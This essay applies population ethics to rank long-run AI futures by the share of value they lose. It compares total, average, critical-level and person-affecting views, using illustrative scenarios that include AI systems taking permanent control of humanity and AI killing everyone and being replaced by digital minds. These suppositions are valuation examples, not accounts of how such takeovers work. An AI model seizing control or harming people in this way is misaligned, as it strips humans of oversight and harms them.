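# How population ethics changes the ranking of AI futures by share of value lost

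## The measure, the population views and five example futures

Population ethics is the part of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. It matters for artificial intelligence because the long-run outcomes people expect from AI differ in who exists and how many. Everyone might die. Humans might live on in comfort while AI systems run the world. Machines with good lives might replace humanity. Humanity might also keep control and either spread through space in enormous numbers or stay small. How much value each outcome would lose, compared with the best possible outcome, depends on how much one values additional people existing. Philosophers call a rule for comparing such outcomes a population axiology, and they disagree about which one is right.

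### What a probability of doom leaves out

Arguments about AI risk often rely on a single number, P(doom), which is a person's probability that AI brings about a catastrophe. In *Taboo P(doom)*, a short forum post, Barnard objects that the number covers two very different cases. In one, everyone dies. In the other, humanity misses 99.99% of the value that a total utilitarian sees in the future, but everyone who is born lives very well. Two people can report the same P(doom) when one is imagining humans killed for their atoms and the other a slow loss of control in which nobody dies. Barnard thinks that preventing these plausibly takes different work. A commenter under the post also divided "everyone dies" into two cases, one where the remaining machines are dumb and worthless and one where they are conscious and spreading a rich culture.

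There is a little evidence that people use the word "doom" differently. *Quick polls on AGI doom*, an informal survey on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked readers for the mildest scenario they would still call doom. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever people can do.) The options ranged from a catastrophe of suffering, through extinction and a bloodless AGI takeover in which human welfare rises quickly, to a future in which humans stay in control and every group becomes much better off but inequality grows. Of 21 respondents, about 80% did not count disempowerment as doom. Twelve gave a probability of mass loss of life, with a median of 15%, and the median for disempowerment without mass loss of life was also 15%. Someone who held both median estimates would report a P(doom) of 15% or 30%, depending only on whether they counted disempowerment as doom.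 The sample is too small and self-selected to show reliably how common each usage is, but it is enough to show that the usage isn't settled.

Alternatively, we can grade each outcome by the share of the future's possible value that it would lose. This distinguishes futures that a single probability groups together, but only if their values differ. On a total utilitarian view, Barnard's two cases still get almost the same grade, with losses of 100% and 99.99%. Someone who cares mainly about how well people's lives go, rather than how many people there are, could put them at opposite ends of the scale. The grade therefore means little unless we state the population axiology behind it.

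### From lost potential to a fraction of value

Grading futures by lost value grew out of the literature on existential risk. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2013) defined an existential risk as one that threatens either the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or the "permanent and drastic destruction of ...". Even without going extinct, humanity might stagnate forever short of technological maturity, the point at which its productivity and control over nature are close to the feasible maximum. It might also reach maturity in a dismally flawed form, or reach it in good shape and ruin its prospects afterwards. Another forum post, *Low P(x-risk) as the Bailey for Low P(doom)*, points out that strong permanent disempowerment falls within Bostrom's definition, although many people would not call it doom.

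To estimate the size of such a loss, Bostrom assumed that lives usually have significant positive value, that two similar lives have twice the value of one, and that it makes no difference when a life occurs or whether the person already exists. He noted that these simplifying assumptions could be relaxed. They are close to the total view, though the later definitions may not be. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, there would be at least 10^16 lives. If civilization spreads through space and minds can run on computers, his estimate is 10^52.

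Bostrom drew from this a rule of thumb he called maxipok, which is to maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. The rule has the same weakness as P(doom), since it sorts futures into two bins and leaves out differences within each bin. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, describes a case where this goes wrong. In it, small terrorist groups have acquired bioweapons that could kill everyone. The world's governments can cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to zero by forming a strong world government, but civilisation would then be more authoritarian, less diverse and 5% less valuable at all future times. A follower of maxipok would form the world government, giving up 5% of the future's value to remove a 1% chance of losing all of it.

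Sorting futures into two bins would do little harm if nearly all likely futures were either close to worthless or close to the best. In a passage that the essay quotes, Bostrom wrote that the usefulness of his concept depends on how sharply likely scenarios divide into very good and very bad ones. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives a simple reason to doubt that they do. An immortal dictator with permanent control of the world could create a society of almost any value, from terrible to excellent, depending on what the dictator wanted, and it's hard to see why an all-powerful ruler would have to end up wanting what is good.

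Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) had discussed this problem a decade earlier in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, also using an example about dictators. Suppose a totalitarian regime takes over the earth with no possibility of escape, lasts for thousands of years, and ends when a supervolcano starves everyone. The regime caused most of the damage, not the volcano, and Bostrom's definition handles this correctly. Now suppose there is a slight chance of escape. It seems wrong to deny that the takeover was an existential catastrophe, because people who worry about such catastrophes want to prevent events like this. Yet if humanity does escape, the loss was not permanent. They argue that the problem arises because "potential isn't binary", and they instead define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, which is the average value of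 all possible futures, weighted by their probability.

Suppose the future is worth 100 in expectation, life under the regime is worth nothing, and there is a 10% chance of an escape that would restore the full 100. The takeover then reduces expected value from 100 to 10. If escape later becomes impossible, the remaining 10 is lost too. On Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition, both events are existential catastrophes, because each destroys most of the expected value that remained at the time. They leave the meaning of "value" open, as whatever we care about and want in the world. A population axiology is one way to specify it.

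There is a gap in the 2015 definition, though, because a fraction of value needs a starting point. Half of today's temperature is one thing in Celsius and quite another in Fahrenheit, and nobody has an obvious zero for the value of a whole history of the world. The universe may also contain a lot of value that human extinction would leave untouched, such as the pleasures of aliens whom humans never meet. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, closes the gap by taking a difference. The value of the future of humanity is, for her, the amount that would disappear if humanity went immediately but painlessly extinct. The aliens appear on both sides of the subtraction and drop out, and so does any arbitrary zero. One version of her definition then counts an event C as an existential catastrophe if

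$$E[V] - E[V \mid C] > f \times (E[V] - E[V \mid X])$$

where V is value, E is its expectation on the evaluator's evidence, the bar means "given that", X is immediate painless extinction, and f is a large fraction. Greaves suggests 90% for f but finds 50% reasonable too, and she welcomes the vagueness because the concept itself is vague.

This version can count a discovery as a catastrophe. Suppose people living under a dictatorship still hope to overthrow it, and then discover that powerful AI has made it permanent. Expected value falls sharply given the discovery, so the discovery counts as a catastrophe even though the harm dates from the takeover. Greaves leans towards a variant in which only what C would bring about matters, not what C is evidence for. Grading complete futures instead of events avoids the problem, since a complete future leaves nothing more to find out. The same subtraction,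 with values in place of expected values, then gives the share of value that the future fails to realise.

Greaves also notes that extinction can serve as the benchmark for very bad outcomes only if premature extinction is itself very bad. She grants that whether it is depends partly on one's population axiology.

### A scale from extinction to the best feasible future

Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, put complete futures on a scale where extinction is 0 and a best feasible future is 1. Extinction here means that the human population falls to zero and no morally valuable successor replaces it. A best feasible future is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, so the chance of doing better is one in ten thousand. They call a future "mostly great" if its value is above 0.5, and "near-best", or a eutopia, if it is above 0.9. These thresholds are only labels,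 so going from 0.10 to 0.20 gains exactly as much as going from 0.45 to 0.55.

Preferences between gambles define the numbers in between. A future has the value 0.3 if getting it for certain is as good as a gamble with a 30% chance of the best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction. This works for any moral view whose comparisons of gambles satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. Such a view must compare every pair of prospects, and its comparisons must be transitive. No outcome may be so good or so bad that the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else. Mixing the same third prospect, in the same proportion, into both sides of a comparison must not reverse it. Some moral views fail these conditions, most obviously those on which certain pairs of outcomes are not comparable, and the scale may not exist for them.

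The share of value forgone by a future X is then

$$\text{loss of } X = 1 - \frac{V(X) - V(\text{extinction})}{V(\text{best}) - V(\text{extinction})}$$

If extinction has the value 20, X has 50 and the best future has 120, then X realises 30 of the 100 units at stake, so its loss is 0.7. Doubling every value and adding 1,000 gives 1,040, 1,100 and 1,240. X then realises 60 of 200 units, and its loss is still 0.7. Without subtracting the value of extinction, the loss would have been about 0.58 on the original numbers and 0.11 on the new ones, although the futures were the same. The formula gives 0 for the best future, 1 for extinction and more than 1 for any future worse than extinction. It presupposes that the best future is better than extinction, because otherwise there is no gap to take a share of.

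This fraction differs from Greaves's in its denominator. She divides by the value humanity could expect before the event, whereas Moorhouse and MacAskill divide by the value it could get if things went extremely well. If the expected value of the future today is 0.3 on their 0-to-1 scale, an event that cuts it to 0.03 destroys 90% of expected value and is a clear existential catastrophe by her standard. On their scale, the loss is 0.27. Neither number is wrong, but they measure different things, and only dividing by the value of the best future puts every possible outcome on a common scale.

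The link to gambles also shows how strong a claim a high loss figure is. Giving a pleasant future a loss of 0.7 means that one should be willing to trade it for a gamble with a 70% chance of extinction and a 30% chance of the best future. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that most value probably lies in a narrow range of futures, and they accept that, if so, we should prefer a 60–40 gamble between eutopia and extinction to a guarantee of any of many futures that seem wonderful. A reader who finds that absurd has a reason to doubt either the loss figure or the theory of value that produced it.

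Two people can agree on which of any two worlds is better and still disagree about the shares, because V also depends on their attitude to risk. One of the paper's illustrations is a "common-sense utopia", with a hundred billion happy and free people alive at any time. The paper gives it a value of 0.0001 (a loss of 0.9999) on an example of a view where value grows in proportion to the amount of good in the world, and 0.8 (a loss of 0.2) on one where value levels off towards a ceiling. Both views could rank worlds by their total welfare and differ only over how much risk to run for a bigger total. A population axiology therefore determines the loss only when combined with an assumption about risk. The simplest assumption is risk neutrality, which means using the sums and averages below directly as V in the formula.

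### Four ways of valuing a population

Population axiologies use welfare, a number that measures how well a whole life goes for the one who lives it. N is the number of people who ever live, and Q is their average welfare.

On the total view, or totalism, the value of a world is the sum of everyone's welfare, N × Q. On the average view it is Q, so the number of people doesn't matter in itself. On a critical-level view, an added life improves the world only by the amount its welfare exceeds some fixed positive level α, so the value of a world is N × (Q − α). Adding a life that is worth living but falls below α therefore makes the world worse. Person-affecting views share the idea that outcomes matter through their effects on particular people, but they have no single formula. Greaves's *Population axiology* distinguishes several, including presentism, which counts only the people who exist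 now, and necessitarianism, which counts only those who exist in every option under comparison. In the simplest version of either, the value of a world is N₀ × Q₀, the number of people who count times their average welfare.

*Population Ethics*, an introductory online article, compares world A, which has 100 people at welfare 10, with world B, which has 200 people at welfare 5. The table extends the comparison to all four views, using an arbitrary critical level of 3. In the person-affecting row, the hundred people in A are assumed to exist in B too and to be the only ones who count.

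| View | Value of a world | A: 100 people at 10 | B: 200 people at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | N × Q | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Average | Q | 10 | 5 |
| Critical-level, α = 3 | N × (Q − α) | 700 | 400 |
| Person-affecting | N₀ × Q₀ | 1,000 | 500 |

The total view is indifferent between the two worlds. If B had one more person at welfare 5, the total view would favour B, while the other three views would still favour A. The person-affecting verdict depends heavily on who the people are. If A and B had nobody in common and none of their inhabitants existed yet, presentists and necessitarians would have no one to count, and the formula would give both worlds a value of zero.

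The total view needs a meaningful zero for welfare, which is separate from the zero on the loss scale. According to Greaves, philosophers usually place the welfare zero at the point where a life becomes worth living. Moving it changes how much an extra life is worth on the total view, so it can change the shares of value lost. The shares don't depend on where the zero for the value of whole worlds is set, because the subtraction removes it.

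### Five futures

The next table describes five futures in enough detail to apply any of the four formulas to them. The numbers are illustrative assumptions, not forecasts. Every future begins with the same 10 billion people alive now, and welfare is measured per lifetime.

| Future | What happens | Welfare of the 10 billion existing people | Number of later lives | Welfare of each later life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
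| Vast flourishing | Humanity survives, and very many excellent lives follow | 10 | 10^20 | 10 |
| Small flourishing civilization | Humanity survives and stays small, with slightly better lives | 10 | 10^12 | 12 |
| Disempowerment without death | AI systems take permanent control, people live on in comfort, and the AIs do nothing of value | 5 | 10^11 | 5 |
| Digital replacement | AI systems kill everyone, and very many digital minds with modestly good lives follow | 1 | 10^20 | 2 |
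| Extinction | Everyone dies, and no successor of moral value follows | 1 | 0 | none |

Vast flourishing has 10^20 lives, which is ten thousand times Bostrom's figure for an Earth that stays habitable for another billion years and a tiny fraction of his figure for a civilization of software minds. The small civilization has a hundred later lives for every person alive today. Disempowerment without death has ten for every person alive today, all of them human and each half as good as a life in vast flourishing. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a similar case, in which a misaligned superintelligence leaves a future of almost no value but conserves *Homo sapiens*, much as humans have conserved giant pandas, though the people in disempowerment without death are comfortable.

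Existing people have a welfare of 1 in both futures where they die, because their lives end early. The two futures differ only in what comes afterwards. Digital replacement kills every human but is not extinction in Moorhouse and MacAskill's sense, because successors with moral value follow. Part of the stipulation is that these successors have welfare and that it can be measured in the same units as human welfare.

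Everyone within a group has the same welfare, so inequality plays no role. The set-up also leaves out animals and people who have already died. Leaving out the dead doesn't affect the results on the total and critical-level views, because past lives would add the same amount to every row and the subtraction would cancel it. The person-affecting formulas don't need past lives either. On the average view, however, past lives would move every average towards their own level, and would move it most where few later lives follow. The averages here therefore include only people who are alive now or live later.

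Nobody is born later in the extinction future, so the only people who exist in all five futures are the 10 billion alive today. Presentism and necessitarianism therefore count the same people when we compare all five, but they could count different people when we compare two futures in which some of the same people are born later.

A list of five futures has no meaningful 99.99th percentile, so "best" means the best of the five on the view in use, and different views can have different best futures. The share of value each future loses therefore depends on which futures are on the list. If we added a sixth future that was better than the other five on some view, the gap in value between extinction and the best future would widen on that view. Every original future that is better than extinction would then lose a larger share, even though nobody's life in it had changed.

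## The total view, which adds up every life

The total view values a future by adding up the welfare of everyone who lives in it. In vast flourishing, the 10 billion existing people contribute 10^10 × 10 = 10^11 units of welfare, and the later lives contribute 10^20 × 10 = 10^21. In the extinction future, existing people contribute only 10^10 units, and no one lives later. The difference between the two totals is about 10^21 units.

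| Future | Total welfare | Gain over extinction | Share of value forgone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vast flourishing | about 10^21 | about 10^21 | 0% |
| Digital replacement | about 2 × 10^20 | 2 × 10^20 | 80% |
| Small flourishing civilization | 1.21 × 10^13 | 1.209 × 10^13 | 99.9999988% |
| Disempowerment without death | 5.5 × 10^11 | 5.4 × 10^11 | 99.99999995% |
| Extinction | 10^10 | 0 | 100% |

The small civilization keeps about 1.2 parts in 100 million of the value at stake, and disempowerment without death keeps about 5 parts in 10 billion. Someone who accepts these figures should give up a guaranteed small flourishing civilization for a 1 in 80 million chance of vast flourishing, with extinction otherwise. They should give up guaranteed disempowerment without death for the same gamble even if the chance of vast flourishing were only 1 in 1.8 billion.

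### Why scale decides the ranking

Existing people barely affect these totals, so a future's share of the value is roughly its number of later lives times their average welfare, each divided by the corresponding figure for vast flourishing. This gives 1 × 0.2 for digital replacement and 10^-8 × 1.2 for the small civilization. Across the four futures with later lives, welfare per life varies by a factor of six and the number of lives by a factor of a billion, so the totals depend almost entirely on the number of lives. For the small civilization to lose only 50%, each later life would need a welfare of about 500 million instead of 12.

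Killing every living human also makes little difference to the total. It lowers the welfare of 10 billion people from 10 to 1, a loss of 9 × 10^10 units, which is less than one part in 10 billion of the gap. Another 45 billion digital lives would make up for it. Digital replacement loses 80% because the successors' lives are only modestly good. If their lives were as good as those in vast flourishing, which is a separate question, the loss would be practically zero.

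Disempowerment without death looks much better than extinction in absolute terms. Its total welfare is 55 times as high, and the difference is worth as much as 54 billion extra lives at a welfare of 10. But the loss is a share of 10^21, so this difference barely changes it. Even if everyone in the disempowered future had a welfare of 10 instead of 5, the future would keep only about one part in a billion. On the total view, then, almost all of the loss comes from the 10^20 lives that never begin, rather than from how people live under AI control.

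This is why MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, treats permanent disempowerment, like extinction, as a near-total loss of value. Whether it is one depends on what the AI systems do with the resources they take. If the AI systems in the example also created 10^20 minds with a welfare of 2, disempowerment without death would lose 80% of the value, the same share as digital replacement.

### How much of the universe a good future needs

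Moorhouse and MacAskill get a similar result by counting resources instead of lives. They call a view linear if the most value a civilization can attain grows roughly in proportion to the matter, energy, space and time it controls. The total view is the standard example, since twice as many galaxies can hold about twice as many good lives. On their figures, humanity's descendants could affect 20 billion galaxies. An ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would therefore attain one 20-billionth of the best feasible value, assuming nobody else would put the other galaxies to extremely good use.

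A civilization must use resources well as well as control them. If it gets 60% of the best possible value from each unit, it needs five-sixths of all reachable resources to attain half of the best feasible value. Moorhouse and MacAskill think most uses would fall far below 60%. On a linear view, each unit of resources adds its value independently, so some arrangement yields the most value per unit, and the best future repeats it as often as possible. That arrangement might be a planet that lasts for an epoch, or a moment of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect value per unit to be fat-tailed, meaning that a few uses are far better than nearly all the others. They cite, among other evidence, a survey in which over half of the respondents rated their most intense experience as at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

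That evidence is thin, and *Beyond Existential Risk* takes no position on the point. The perceived strength of light, sound and weight grows roughly with the logarithm of the stimulus, which suggests thinner tails. The essay also describes a choice between ten years as good as the best moments of your life and a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best possible experience, with ten neutral years otherwise. If the guaranteed years seem better, you probably don't think the best possible experience is a thousand times better than the best you have had. So the claim that a linear view requires nearly perfect use of resources is less certain than the claim that it requires using most of them.

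The resource argument also applies to vast flourishing, which loses 0% only because it is the best of the five futures. If the ceiling were instead Bostrom's 10^52 lives, each with a welfare of 10, vast flourishing would keep one part in 10^32 of the value and be as hard to distinguish from extinction as disempowerment is now. A larger population with lower welfare could also have a higher total. If the same resources could support 10^22 lives with a welfare of 1, the total would be ten times higher, and vast flourishing would lose 90%.

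### The case for counting every life

The best argument for accepting these figures starts with a single good life. If adding that life makes the world better, it should do so by the same amount whenever and wherever the person lives, because the date and place make no difference to how well the life goes. The improvement also shouldn't shrink because many other people live far away, unknown to this person. If this holds for every life, 10^20 equally good lives are worth 10^20 times as much as one.

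The total view is separable, meaning that its ranking of our options doesn't depend on distant lives. Without separability, what we ought to do today could depend on how well life went in ancient societies or goes in alien civilizations, which *Beyond Existential Risk* treats as absurd. Critical-level views are separable too, because they also add up one number per life.

Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by MacAskill, gives a second argument, which it attributes to C. I. Lewis and R. M. Hare. You compare outcomes by imagining that you will live every life in each one, one after another. This is meant to make the idea that ethics should be impartial more precise. In the small civilization you would live about 10^12 lives with a welfare of 12, and in vast flourishing about 10^20 lives with a welfare of 10. It seems worth giving up two units of welfare per life to have a hundred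 million times as many lives.

Both arguments rely on the premise that an additional good life is a gain. Imagining one observer who lives through everyone's life makes the premise feel natural, because more good lives would give that observer more good experiences. But no such person exists, and someone who never exists doesn't miss anything. Anyone who rejects the premise can reject the table while still agreeing that place and date are irrelevant.

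### Fanaticism

The most common objection to the total view's figures concerns the gambles they favor. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a guarantee of their common-sense utopia with a gamble that offers a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and otherwise ends in extinction. Common-sense utopia stays within the solar system, so on a linear view the gamble is vastly better. (They give this utopia a value of 0.0001 in another example, but that can only be a placeholder, because taken literally it would make the guarantee about ten times better than the gamble.) Among the five futures, a 0.001% chance of vast flourishing is worth about 800 times as much as a guaranteed small flourishing civilization.

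Philosophers call this fanaticism. For any guaranteed good, however large, and any chance of winning a prize, however small, a big enough prize makes the gamble better. In Forethought's example, even a gamble with a 99.99999% chance of a billion billion galaxies of extreme suffering is better than a guaranteed billion galaxies of bliss, as long as the outcome in the other 0.00001% of cases is good enough.

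Someone who holds a linear view can still refuse the gamble because, as MacAskill points out, a theory of which prospects are better can be combined with a moral rule against taking such risks. The rule would not change the loss figures, which depend only on which prospects are better. But MacAskill adds that it seems wrong even to rate the gamble so highly, and anyone who shares that reaction has to change the figures.

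Changing them causes problems too, as *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows with a story. You are dying, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999, then keeps offering trades that each multiply the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Each trade looks good on its own, but after 50,000 of them you have what looks like a terrible deal, a ticket for 10^50,000 years with less than one chance in 10^21 of working.

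"A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values" proves that every theory of risky prospects must accept one of three things. It can be reckless, in which case you should give up any sure good for a tiny chance of a sufficiently large one. It can be timid, so that at some point a tiny increase in risk outweighs any increase in the prize, however large. Or it can deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. The standard theory, which ranks prospects by their expected value, is reckless exactly when value has no upper limit, and is otherwise timid. Utilitarianism combined with that theory is reckless about creating good lives.

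### Putting a ceiling on value

The natural way to avoid fanaticism while keeping the total view's ranking is to let value level off as total welfare grows. *Beyond Existential Risk* calls this bounded total utilitarianism: add up everyone's welfare, then apply a function that always increases but never passes some upper limit. A simple example is

$$V = 1 - e^{-W/10^{13}}$$

where W is a future's gain in total welfare over extinction. Extinction gets the value 0, and no future can get more than 1. A future with W = 10^13, equivalent to a trillion lives at a welfare of 10, gets 63% of the way. The small civilization has W/10^13 = 1.209, so its loss is e^-1.209, or about 30%. For disempowerment without death the exponent is only 0.054, and the loss is about 95%. Digital replacement is so far along the flat part of the curve that it loses about 0%.

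These results depend heavily on the constant.

| Constant in the formula | Small flourishing civilization | Disempowerment without death | Digital replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^11 | about 0% | 0.5% | about 0% |
| 10^13 | 30% | 95% | about 0% |
| 10^15 | 98.8% | 99.9% | about 0% |
| 10^22 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 79% |

If the constant is large enough, all five futures lie on the steep, nearly straight part of the curve, and the results are nearly the same as the linear figures. A small constant leaves little to gain. At 10^11, for example, the people alive today would secure 59% of all possible value just by living out their lives at a welfare of 10. *Beyond Existential Risk* makes the general point that most surviving futures can come close to the limit, without humanity already being close to it, only if the limit falls within a fairly small range.

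The function always increases, so the order of the futures in every row is the same as on the plain total view. A bound therefore doesn't help anyone who objected to the total view for ranking digital replacement above the small civilization. With the constant at 10^13, digital replacement, in which everyone alive today dies, is about as good as vast flourishing.

The formula is also timid in Beckstead and Thomas's sense. Vast flourishing has five times the total welfare of digital replacement, yet under the formula, a guarantee of digital replacement isn't worth trading for a gamble that leads to vast flourishing but carries even a one-in-a-trillion risk of extinction. The formula also violates separability, because the value a civilization adds depends on what exists elsewhere. The first small civilization adds 70 percentage points of value, a second one just like it in another galaxy adds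 21, and a third adds 6, although the people in the third live just as well as those in the first.

### A bound on the universe or on humanity's part

Because W measures the gain over extinction, the formula limits what humanity can contribute. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider it more natural to limit the value of the universe as a whole, and argue that this would restore the linear results in practice. The universe is very large, perhaps infinite, and probably contains a vast number of alien civilizations, so humanity can change its total value only slightly. Over that small range the value curve is almost straight, so twice the welfare would be worth about twice as much, and the small civilization would again lose almost everything.

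Whether this holds depends on how quickly the curve flattens as well as on the size of the universe. Suppose there are 10^30 units of welfare elsewhere. If the constant in the formula is also 10^30, everything humanity could add is a billionth of it, and the losses are linear. If the constant stays at 10^13, the welfare elsewhere shrinks the value of every human future by the same factor, so the shares don't change, and the small civilization still loses 30%. But that factor is e^-(10^17), so the difference in value between extinction and vast flourishing would be practically nothing. The argument works only if the rest of the universe hasn't already brought value close to the limit, or if the curve flattens more slowly than an exponential. Most people who want a bound would probably accept one of these conditions, since otherwise it hardly matters whether humanity survives.

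A bound on humanity's own contribution avoids the linear results if it is low enough, but it can favour the prospect that is worse for the universe. Suppose a distant alien civilization is equally likely to be worth 0 or 10 units. Plan A adds 10 units in either case, for a total of 10 or 20. Plan B adds 21 units if the aliens are worth 0 and 1 unit if they are worth 10, for a total of 21 or 11. Plan B is better for the universe, because its two equally likely totals, 11 and 21, are each higher than Plan A's 10 and 20. But if the value of humanity's contribution levels off after about 10 units, Plan A ranks higher, because adding 21 units is hardly better than adding 10, while adding 1 is much worse. This ranking violates the principle of stochastic dominance, which MacAskill counts among the major problems with such bounds.

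If the bounded function is applied to good and bad lives separately and the results are then combined, a tiny share of suffering can greatly reduce total value. In a variant of vast flourishing, one later life in 100 million has a welfare of −10. On the plain total view, this lowers value by two parts in 100 million. With separate functions and the constant at 10^13, the bad lives alone subtract 63% of the maximum possible value, and no number of additional good lives can compensate. Moorhouse and MacAskill calculate that if common-sense utopia around one star reaches half the maximum value, a civilization spread across 10^22 stars falls short of half when a single part in 10^22 of it is bad.

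Alternatively, one can subtract the bad from the good first and apply the function to the net total. If a future contained millions of galaxies of misery and just enough flourishing galaxies to cancel them out, it would be no better than extinction. Adding one common-sense utopia around one star would turn it into a mostly great future. Moorhouse and MacAskill find it strange that such a small change in the balance could matter so much.

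The net-total version may also favour extinction. It seems plausible that a hellish future ten times as large is about ten times as bad, so badness has no obvious limit even if goodness does. According to *Beyond Existential Risk*, if common-sense utopia around one star is already close to the upper limit, then a universe optimized for suffering across 10^22 star systems is over 10^22 times as bad as the best future is good. Humanity's survival would then be bad in expectation if it had more than a 1 in 10^22 chance of leading to such a universe. Someone who adopted the upper limit to stop tiny chances of a wonderful future from dominating their decisions would still have them dominated by tiny chances of a terrible one.

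Forethought's draft proposes a different kind of bound that applies to each region in the space of possible experiences. Near-duplicates of an experience add less and less value, while a very different good experience still adds nearly its full amount. The draft acknowledges that the view's implications in some very bad worlds are hard to accept. Under this view, the assessment of the five futures would depend on how much the 10^20 lives in vast flourishing or digital replacement differ from one another, which the descriptions of those futures don't specify.

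## The average view, which favours small and excellent populations

The average view divides a future's total welfare by the number of people in it. The small civilization has 1.21 × 10^13 units of welfare and 1.01 × 10^12 people, for an average of 11.98. Everyone in vast flourishing has a welfare of 10, so the average is also 10. In digital replacement, the average is 2, and the 10 billion people killed barely affect it because there are 10^20 digital minds.

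| Future | Average welfare | Gain over extinction | Share of value forgone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small flourishing civilization | 11.98 | 10.98 | 0% |
| Vast flourishing | 10 | 9 | 18% |
| Disempowerment without death | 5 | 4 | 64% |
| Digital replacement | 2 | 1 | 91% |
| Extinction | 1 | 0 | 100% |

The small civilization ranks first because its later lives are two units better, which a hundred million times as many lives can't outweigh. Its own size barely matters either, since its average would still be 11.8 with a tenth as many later lives.

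On the average view, disempowerment without death keeps 36% of the value at stake, compared with 5 parts in 10 billion on the total view. People in that future live half as well as those in vast flourishing and five times as well as those whose lives end early. Only average wellbeing matters on this view, so the 10^20 lives that never begin are not counted as a loss.

If we rank risky prospects by their expected average welfare, these shares imply that we should give up guaranteed vast flourishing for an 83% chance of the small civilization and a 17% chance of extinction. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, treat expected average welfare as the natural default, though they admit there is little to support it. They also mention a rival rule, which divides expected total welfare by the expected number of people. On that rule, a 50% risk of extinction would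 lower the value of the small civilization only from 11.98 to 11.87, because the extinction branch adds so few people to the expected population. The shares in the table would then be little help in deciding which gambles to accept.

The zero point of the scale is also less stable than on the total view. Extinction has an average of 1 only because the last people die young. Suppose they die later, with a lifetime welfare of 3 in both futures where AI kills them. The average for extinction rises to 3, while digital replacement stays at 2 and becomes worse than extinction, with a loss of 111%. Disempowerment without death now loses 78%, even though that future is unchanged.

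### Why anyone would average

The average view avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, the total view's implication that for any population of excellent lives, some much larger population of lives barely worth living is better. Grill (2023) makes a more positive case in *The Sum of Averages*, arguing that the number of future people doesn't seem important to many of us, as long as there are enough of them for rich and varied lives and the population continues through time.

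The plain average view doesn't guarantee that last condition. In a variant where the 10 billion people alive today all reach a welfare of 12 and have no children, the average is 12, so this extinction ranks above all five futures. Grill lists "Minimalism", the preference for a tiny population over a very large and happy one, among the standard objections to the view.

Another objection is that the average view can rank adding a bad life above adding lives worth living, which philosophers call the Sadistic Conclusion. *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* (Tarsney, Geruso and Spears, 2023) gives an example with ten people who each have a welfare of 10. Adding one person at −1 lowers the average to 9, while adding two people at 1 lowers it to 8.5, so the average view ranks the first addition higher.

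### The ancient dead

The averages above leave out everyone who has already died. Suppose we include 100 billion past people, each with a welfare of 1. The average for vast flourishing stays at about 10, because 100 billion people are too few to noticeably change an average over 10^20. The average for the small civilization falls to 10.99, and for disempowerment without death to 3.10. The order of the five futures stays the same, but the loss from disempowerment rises from 64% to 79%, and the loss from vast flourishing falls from 18% to 10%.

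This ranking depends on how many people have already lived, though. If there were about 222 billion past people at a welfare of 1, the small civilization and vast flourishing would tie, and if there were more, vast flourishing would rank higher.

The average view faces the Egyptology objection, which Tarsney, Geruso and Spears trace to Jeff McMahan in 1981. In the usual illustration, from Derek Parfit in 1984, the average view implies that whether it is good to have a child can depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived, because their welfare helps determine whether the child would raise or lower the average. Yet the parents can't affect the Egyptians, and the Egyptians make no difference to the child's life. The problem arises because the average view, unlike the total view, isn't separable.

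One reply is to average only over the people our choices could still affect, which excludes the Egyptians by definition. The table at the start of this section does something similar. Tarsney and Thomas object that making the world better is easy to understand as a reason to act, but it is much harder to see why improving the average within one's own causal future is a reason if the world as a whole gets worse.

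They also show that two people who both accept the restriction can work against each other. Alice acts first and must create either one person at welfare 0, who will be dead before Bob chooses, or one person at −1, who will live in Bob's time. Bob must then create either three people at 5 or one person at 6. If Alice picks the life at 0, Bob ignores it because it is in his past, and he creates the one person at 6. If she picks the life at −1, Bob counts it and creates the three people at 5, since that gives an average of 3.5 instead of 2.5. Alice foresees this and picks the life at −1, because an average of 3.5 is better than the 3 she would get from one life at 0 and one at 6. Both would have preferred the life at 0 followed by the three people at 5.

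Grill would repair the view by averaging the lifetime welfare of the people born in each period and adding up these averages. A good future then gains value by lasting longer, and the Egyptians' welfare no longer affects whether to have a child today. But Tarsney and colleagues point out that contemporaries can be just as irrelevant. An ancient Mesoamerican deciding whether to have a child would still have to consider the welfare of the Egyptians across the Atlantic, whom she could never have heard of.

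A worse problem is that the sum of averages can rise when everyone is worse off. Suppose two people born in the first period have welfare 21 and 31, and one born in the second has 11. The averages are 26 and 11, which sum to 37. Now suppose each person has one unit less, and the person who had 21 is born in the second period instead. The averages become 30 and 15, so the sum rises to 45, even though the same three people exist and each has a worse life. Under the plain average view, such a change is never an improvement, so it is hard to see why anyone would switch to the sum of averages to avoid the objection about the Egyptians.

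A better defence might be that every view has some version of the problem. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, notes that many people regard sensitivity to distant populations as a serious drawback of average views, but that it is very hard to avoid completely once risk is involved. That makes the objection less decisive, but a large difference of degree remains, since on the total view the welfare of the dead cancels out of every comparison between outcomes that are certain.

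### What happens when most lives are out of reach

Tarsney and Thomas use "background population" for the lives that exist at the same welfare levels whatever we choose. It includes the dead and would include any distant aliens. As this population grows, the average view starts to behave like a critical-level view.

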